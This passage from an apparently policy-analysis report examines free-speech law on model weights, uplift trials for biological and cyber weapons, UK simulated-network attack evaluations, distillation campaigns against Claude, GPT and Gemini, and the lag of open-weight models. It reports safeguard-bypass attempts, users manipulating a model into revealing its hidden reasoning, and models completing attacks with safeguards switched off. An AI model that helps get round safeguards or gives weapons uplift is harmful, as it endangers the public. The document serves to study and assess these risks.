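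In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the comparison with music in a case about a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed people files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only if the particular use expresses or communicates ideas, and that it doesn't cover purely functional code (opinion reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). It compared such code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey to respond.

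Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to discuss ideas. They say the Ninth Circuit refused protection to object code, which weights resemble. But the Third Circuit has noted that the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, so the precedent is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and calls for free-speech protections in any licensing scheme, whatever the answer. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

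The case for First Amendment protection is stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design safeguards. Mark and Scher reach a similar result by treating the model as a tool through which its user speaks. They don't think courts will recognize the model itself as a speaker.

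First Amendment protection wouldn't make every restriction unlawful. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The law required the helper to know what the group was, but not to intend any violence. CSET argues that the US-person rule avoids the problem of prior restraint because it controls conduct rather than information. *Holder* is a better defence of the rule, because the Court accepted that the law restricted speech and upheld it anyway.

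Foreign users abroad have a weak free-speech claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A US provider could still claim its own right to speak to them, and Americans could object if a rule about foreigners made them lose access to a model.

Procedure may matter as much as the definition of speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow an approval scheme for model releases, including API access, as an administrative prior restraint. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, neither of which was in the June letter.

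### Applying both routes to the engineer

The provider's risks depend on the model's answer and on what the provider knows about the engineer's firm. Suppose first that the fix is new and makes the machine accurate enough to meet a controlled specification. For many milling machines on the international nuclear control list, that means positioning to within 6 micrometres with all available corrections applied. The fix could then be controlled technology or software, and the provider could owe a fine if the engineer's country required a licence, even though nobody at the provider knew what the model had written.

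The engineer's free-speech argument would be weak, and the provider's would depend on which part of the answer the government restricted. An explanation of why the machine drifts as it warms up looks like ordinary speech, but code that only tells the controller how to correct the drift looks more like the functional code that the Third Circuit left unprotected.

If the fix comes from a public manual and the firm makes power-station turbines, the provider has probably broken neither kind of rule. But if the engineer mentions that the machine will cut parts for uranium centrifuges and the provider's staff see the message, the US-person rule would forbid further help without a licence, even help drawn from the public manual.

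Both approaches would miss an engineer who hides the weapons work and asks only about general methods that are not on a control list. If the programme lacks those methods, the model may help it a great deal without anyone breaking a rule on controlled answers or knowingly giving assistance.

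## Measuring how much access adds to a weapon effort

Measuring how much a model helps a weapon effort requires experiments. Researchers, governments and AI companies have run quite a few since 2023, mostly in biology and hacking, with very different results in the two fields. In a large laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with the best chatbots were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with a search engine. In November 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network on every attempt without human help.

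### Uplift and marginal risk

To measure uplift, an experimenter chooses a task and a kind of user, gives some users the model and the others ordinary tools, and compares how they do. For the engineer with the inaccurate machine tool, this might mean finding forty engineers at similar firms, giving half of them the model, and counting how many reach a controlled level of accuracy within a week. There are two ways to express the result:

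- Absolute uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with ordinary tools
- Relative uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with ordinary tools

Suppose 1 beginner in 1,000 could do a task with a search engine, and 4 in 1,000 could do it with a model. The relative uplift is 4, but the absolute uplift is 0.3 percentage points. On an easier task, the model might raise the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, which is a smaller relative uplift (1.5) but a larger absolute one (20 points). If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 3 successes on the first and 200 on the second.

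Absolute uplift is usually more useful for policy, because it leads to an estimate of harm:

- Added harm = number of attempts × absolute uplift × harm from one success

Three extra successes matter far more if the task is starting a pandemic than if it is picking a lock. Trials measure only how access changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. Access might also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up, but a trial can't detect this because the experimenter recruits the participants and tells them what to attempt.

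Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools allow, so it depends on which tools the experimenter counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares the model with "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search, open literature and community forums. None of its examples is another AI model. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer to compare it with a rival's model that people can already use.

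Comparing a model with the internet measures how much AI has added in total, while comparing it with the best rival measures how much one company's decision adds. Both comparisons are reasonable, but if every developer relies on the second, each new model may pass because it is only slightly more helpful than the last, even as the total uplift keeps growing.

The framework also sets a minimum and a maximum level of education and experience for participants. Someone with no training may be unable to use good advice, and a specialist may not need it, so a trial of either group could miss an effect that would be large for people in between.

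### Laboratory and planning trials in biology

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and half used Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot. The participants did not know which model they had and could use no other resources. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

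This is weak evidence that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. With nearly everyone at zero, the trial could have detected a difference only if one model had been far better. The trial also had no group using the internet alone, so it can't show how much either model adds to a search engine. Reflection did not test any of the plans in a laboratory, though it says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

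The best laboratory evidence comes from a trial run by Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not chatbots.

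Participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using chatbots, but no instruction in biology. They had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

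Four people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The absolute uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, and the relative uplift was 0.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot users did better on some other measures. About 69 percent of them grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

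The trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people to detect the gap they expected, with success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots could therefore have modestly reduced success or more than doubled it, but they probably didn't increase it tenfold.

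One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot or other resource, perhaps because beginners learn handling techniques better by watching someone. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Two-fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models had no images to check for mistakes.

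Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a US research institute, have since found another explanation in the participants' conversations, which is that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). For example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Better models would make little difference if poor manual skill were the only obstacle, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with today's models might well have a different result.

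Other evidence also suggests that the advice has improved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites research showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The Active Site trial measured whether beginners could carry out a model's guidance, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, and says nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate the real effect.

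### Question tests and trials with experts

Most tests of a model's dangerous biological knowledge involve no lab work. Experts write hard questions, often about why an experiment failed, and researchers compare the model's answers with those of other experts. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet o3 was among the models available to the beginners in the Active Site trial. These tests measure how well a model answers questions written by experts, but a beginner may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer.

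In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants answered questions and did computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the people with models were 4.16 times more accurate.

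That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. By the formulas above, that is a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. This is still a large effect, and much clearer than anything in the laboratory trial, but the beginners with models got most answers wrong.

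On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems, beginners scored 5 percent without models and 28 percent with them. Experts without models scored 22 percent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so the beginners probably made the results worse at times. A trial with beginners can therefore understate how much a model helps someone who uses it well or lets it do the whole task.

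Models made no clear difference in one long virology design task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without models scored 58 percent, and people with them scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, so participants only had to read it. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right document, which a patient person could do in a library. This evidence is shaky because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

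Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90 percent of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Their conclusion that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse seems too strong, since people answering biology test questions were not trying to make a weapon, and a provider might block a more explicit request. But the finding suggests that safeguards in 2025 let through a good deal of technical help that could contribute to a weapon.

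AI developers run trials before releasing models and publish some of the results in system cards, which are safety reports on particular models. Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 found that the models gave novices noticeable help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and the result contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier trials of this kind for often having too few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10.

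In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The relative uplift of about 1.7 is smaller than Zhang and colleagues found for beginners, but it may be more worrying because a trained biologist is much more likely to be able to carry out a plan. GovAI wants researchers to start testing ways to measure uplift for experts, but warns that such trials will be substantially harder to design.

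Earlier trials, now mainly of historical interest, found no clear uplift from much weaker models. In a RAND trial published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4 also found no statistically significant effect.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

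There is much less public evidence on chemical and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* is meant for all four kinds of weapon, but the RAND and OpenAI trials it describes were both about biology, and their results may not carry over to the other kinds.

The best-known experiment on chemical weapons used a drug-design program, not a chatbot. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small US drug-discovery company reported that they had set the program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers made none of them. The experiment shows that software can search for poisons quickly, but chemists have known how to design nerve agents for decades, so a list of candidates may add little to a weapon effort. Question tests also cover some chemistry, but a model can do well on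 them without improving anyone's chances of making a weapon.

For nuclear weapons, much of the evidence is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, but the detailed findings are not public. An outside researcher who tested whether a model could fill the gaps in a bomb design might produce restricted data. The physical obstacles are also greater than in biology, since a model can't supply enriched uranium or plutonium. A model might still help a government with a nuclear programme solve an engineering problem, but a trial with beginners would be a poor test of that.

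### From a good answer to a working weapon

A weapon effort has to obtain materials, equip a workplace, do the technical work and deliver the result, all without anyone stopping it. Failure at any of these steps can end the effort, so its overall chance of success is a product:

- Chance of a working weapon = chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × … × chance of passing the last step

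Each term is the chance of passing that step after passing the earlier ones. Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 percent chance of getting through everything that follows, so its overall chance is 0.2 percent. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.8 percent. The relative uplift is 4 for both the plan and the whole effort, but the absolute uplift is 60 percentage points for the plan and 0.6 for the whole effort. If a group can't get the materials at all, the absolute uplift for the whole effort is zero no matter how good the plan is.

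Modest help at every step could add up to a lot. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely on each of five separate steps, the whole effort would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The Active Site trial gives little sign of this so far. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three central tasks was only about 1.3, with a range that included no effect, and slightly fewer people in the chatbot group finished them.

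None of these trials covers the whole chain. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and stocks of materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. The trials by Reflection and by Zhang and colleagues involved no physical work. The trials therefore can't show whether a model would help someone set up a laboratory or buy equipment, or how often people would fail at those stages even with its help.

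Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons show how different kinds of failure can combine. The cult had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody, partly because it was a strain meant for vaccines. A knowledgeable adviser might well have caught that mistake. The cult also had trouble producing and spreading the material, and written advice might have helped less there.

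Experiments can't easily reproduce the difficulty of keeping a weapon effort secret. Buying equipment and materials leaves records, and a supplier or neighbour may become suspicious. Using a hosted model adds another record, because its provider can see the questions. This might slightly increase the chance that somebody notices, although a user could avoid that by splitting the work among several accounts.

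States face fewer of these obstacles. A government with laboratories, trained staff and legal control over its own territory may lack only one piece of know-how, and a model that supplies it could help that government much more than it would help a beginner in a garage. The foreign engineer, who already had the machine, was in roughly the same position. Most trials recruit beginners, who are plentiful and easy to compare, so these trials may be measuring the group for which access matters least.

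### Cyberattack tests

Tests of hacking ability usually differ because researchers often let the model do the whole task without a human user. The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by planning and carrying out an attack with many steps. These tests measure capability, not uplift, because they have no comparison group of people working without the model. But if a model needs only a goal to complete an attack, even a user with no skill could in principle use it to carry out the same attack.

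One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company with weak defences. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives both models' scores, including those for a newer version of Mythos Preview that also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

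The AI Security Institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models had already solved it by December. The designers of the earlier company network had deliberately left a way in. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
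| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

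The test conditions make it hard to apply these results to an ordinary account. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models started without login details, but in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

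Other conditions could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than they showed. That seems right for their technical ability, but people defending a live network might still stop them.

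Outside tests also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra raised the success rate from 14 to 63 percent on challenges rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model.

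Safeguards reduce what a public user can get, but it is hard to know by how much. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. One answer is also seldom enough for a whole attack, so the chance of completing an attack could be much lower.

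Real-world attacks suggest that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do more of what they could already do. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency said that AI made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, but that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. In the formula for harm, the number of attempts had risen, even if the chance of each succeeding had not.

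The agency attributed much of this to attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or "illegal API resellers". The resellers are direct evidence that attackers value access even without the weights. The reported attacks don't contradict the institute's findings, because attackers using cheap models or restricted accounts don't have the strongest models with safeguards off.

### When the output is the tool

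Hacking lacks most of the physical steps that separate a good answer from a working biological weapon. In biology, a model's answer is usually an instruction that a person must carry out with materials and equipment, whereas in hacking it may be an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, which the user may be able to run at once. An AI agent can go further by finding the flaw, writing the exploit, running it and correcting its mistakes.

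Cyber results therefore give more direct support than biology results for counting access as proliferation. If a model can complete a realistic attack with its safeguards on and someone defending the target, access to it gives the user something close to a finished weapon. The institute's tests had neither safeguards nor defenders in place, but they covered many more of the steps from plan to attack than the biology trials have. A biology trial can show that access improves people's plans without showing whether anyone could carry them out.

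Closing an attacker's account doesn't remove an exploit the model already delivered, but the exploit may become useless once defenders fix the flaw. A person who learns how to make a pathogen keeps that knowledge, and no update can make it useless. Access may therefore spread more capability at once in hacking, but the capability it spreads in biology may last longer.

A cyberattack on a hospital or power grid can kill people, but a successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill far more. Someone who wants to restrict access because of biological risks has to argue that even a small increase in a very small probability is unacceptable. The probability of a cyberattack is easier to estimate, and the argument is more about how much damage attackers could do and whether the same model would help defenders prevent it.

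The engineer's machine tool falls between the two. The model's code goes straight into the controller, so the engineer needs little skill to use it, but the code is useless without the machine. Laboratory automation could move biology in the same direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists the operation of AI-powered automated laboratories among its concerns. If a user could send a model's instructions to a laboratory where robots did the work, lack of skill would be much less of an obstacle, and the laboratory's checks on its customers would become more important.

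## Checking whether refusing access would stop the spread

A government refuses someone access to a model to keep them from gaining its capabilities. Distillation is one reason to refuse, because a company with access can use the model's answers to train a rival model, which can bring it close to possessing the original. But there is reason to doubt that refusal achieves much, because in December 2026 anyone could download a model about three months behind the best ones on sale.

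### How answers become a rival model

A company that wants to distil a rival's model needs a reasonably good model of its own, the student. It writes prompts in an area where the student is weak, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running any code to see if it works, then trains the student to write what the teacher wrote. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training reduces this quantity:

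- Loss = − average of log P(teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's tokens so far)

P is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher produced. The loss is near zero if the student would almost certainly have produced the same token.

The teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude do this using a marking scheme. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. Distillers also use a teacher to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks.

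The student model gains skill in the areas the prompts covered. Its owner doesn't get the teacher model's weights, architecture or source code, and still has to supply chips and engineers. The student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic considers this loss the main danger.

An outsider distilling a model has less information to train on than the company that owns it. The company can train the new model to match the probability the original gave to every possible next token, while the outsider sees only the token the original chose. Providers also hide much of a model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, and several of the campaigns reported in 2026 tried to extract it.

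### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the letter to two senators in which Anthropic made the June accusation. OpenAI made its own accusation in September, and Johnson (2026) gives the numbers in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

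| Accused company | Accuser | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | OpenAI | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 in those days, 15,000 in all |

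OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the users manipulated the model into repeating its protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. In February, Google's threat researchers described a campaign with a similar aim that used more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models. By December, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers had turned to Gemini because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to distil.

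The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a limit on each account would have caught very little. Anthropic says the campaigns become visible only across accounts, when variations on one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times. That pattern is difficult to see if a reseller mixes the prompts with other traffic, and one reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at once.

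Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it had already refused these companies as customers. The campaigns are evidence that access can spread capability and that refusing access doesn't reliably stop the spread.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than the companies had. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The agencies seem to have been careless with some details. They listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025.

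### What the accused companies say

*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China has rejected the accusation against Moonshot and insists that its AI industry made its progress independently. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is a widely adopted technique and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that AI companies routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is about distilling another company's models.

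The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, after US officials said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Xian's sarcastic answer that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 had also been on sale from 9 to 12 June, and a company can add distilled answers late in training. The dates therefore don't rule out distillation, though they make it unlikely that most of K3's abilities came from Fable.

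Some experts quoted by Shen said the officials had given no evidence, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Copyright matters for whether distillation is theft, but not for whether it spreads capability. Anthropic has described some evidence, saying it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI published no evidence for its attribution and told Johnson it was withholding details "for security reasons".

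### How much ability gets copied

The number of prompts someone sent is a measure of effort and doesn't show how much they gained. Early research suggested the gain could be superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests found that the models had mostly picked up its style and had hardly improved at tasks the training answers didn't cover.

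Distilling reasoning works much better. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using its own model R1 as the teacher and training a much smaller model on about 800,000 saved examples. The smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a difficult school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it scored only 47 percent. These results are strong evidence that training on a model's answers can transfer real ability, at least in mathematics and when the answers include the teacher's full reasoning. They probably overstate what an outsider could get from a provider that hides the reasoning.

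Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison, with and without the disputed answers, for Kimi K3 or any other accused model. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while leading models train on more than ten trillion, so distilled answers can't have replaced ordinary training. But they could easily make up most of the much smaller set of examples used to teach a model to reason or use tools.

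The months after the US companies tightened their defences provide a rough test. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) recalls that Chinese companies then went about two months without a notable release, which many people took as confirmation that they depended on distillation. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came closer to the leading US models than K3 had. 佘 takes this as a counterexample, and Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. But The Information reports that the distillers moved to Gemini instead of stopping, which weakens the counterexample.

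### Whether possible extraction counts as transfer

For nearly all users, being able to extract a capability seems different from having it, much as BIS holds that potential access is not a release. This is an objection to counting their queries as proliferation, but it doesn't apply to a company that has already collected 13 million exchanges.

The distillers were already hiding their locations, so a ban on foreign users wouldn't expose them unless the provider also checked everyone's identity. Those checks would make 25,000 false accounts much more expensive to open, whether or not honest foreigners could still use the model. A provider therefore wouldn't have to treat all foreign accounts as suspect, even if it couldn't tell which ones belonged to a distiller.

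A provider can also make the answers less useful. The three agencies suggest subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. This would reduce what the account transfers without closing it, but if the provider guessed wrong, an honest customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

The distilled skills also matter more for some weapons than others. Anthropic lists coding, reasoning, data analysis and the use of software tools as the main targets of the distillation campaigns, and these are close to the skills needed for a cyberattack. None of these targets is biological, so the campaigns are poor evidence that access to a hosted model spreads the ability to make a pathogen.

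### How far behind the downloadable models are

Export officials use the term foreign availability when buyers can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the controlling country. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because even the supplier can't refuse anyone. If a provider closed the account of the engineer with the inaccurate machine tool, the engineer could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or have another company run it.

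*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the release of the first public closed model to match its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

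Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

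| Measured by | What | When | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that the hacking lag grew between July and October. The table may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. AISI adds that its figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

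### What a few months are worth

A control can't buy more time than this:

- Time gained = lag − time the model has already been available

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department acted three days later. Of the open-weight models that Raschka names, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first to beat Fable's score. Its weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable's release. If the department had kept its order in place and the order had worked perfectly, it would have denied foreigners that general level of ability for a little under five months. An order in early October would have done so for about a month. This fits the estimate of a few months at most by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of nonproliferation.

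Five months is enough time to update a web browser, but not to replace the equipment in a power station. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. If defenders also lack the model during that time, or do nothing with it, the lag only postpones the attacks.

Refusing access is already too late to stop some attacks. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Delivering fixes to users faster would help prevent these attacks, but keeping hosted models from foreigners would not.

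*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded in June that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That seems a little premature. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. An attacker who needed the strongest model therefore still had a reason to want an account with its provider.

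Users who are refused access may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it used for comparison. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

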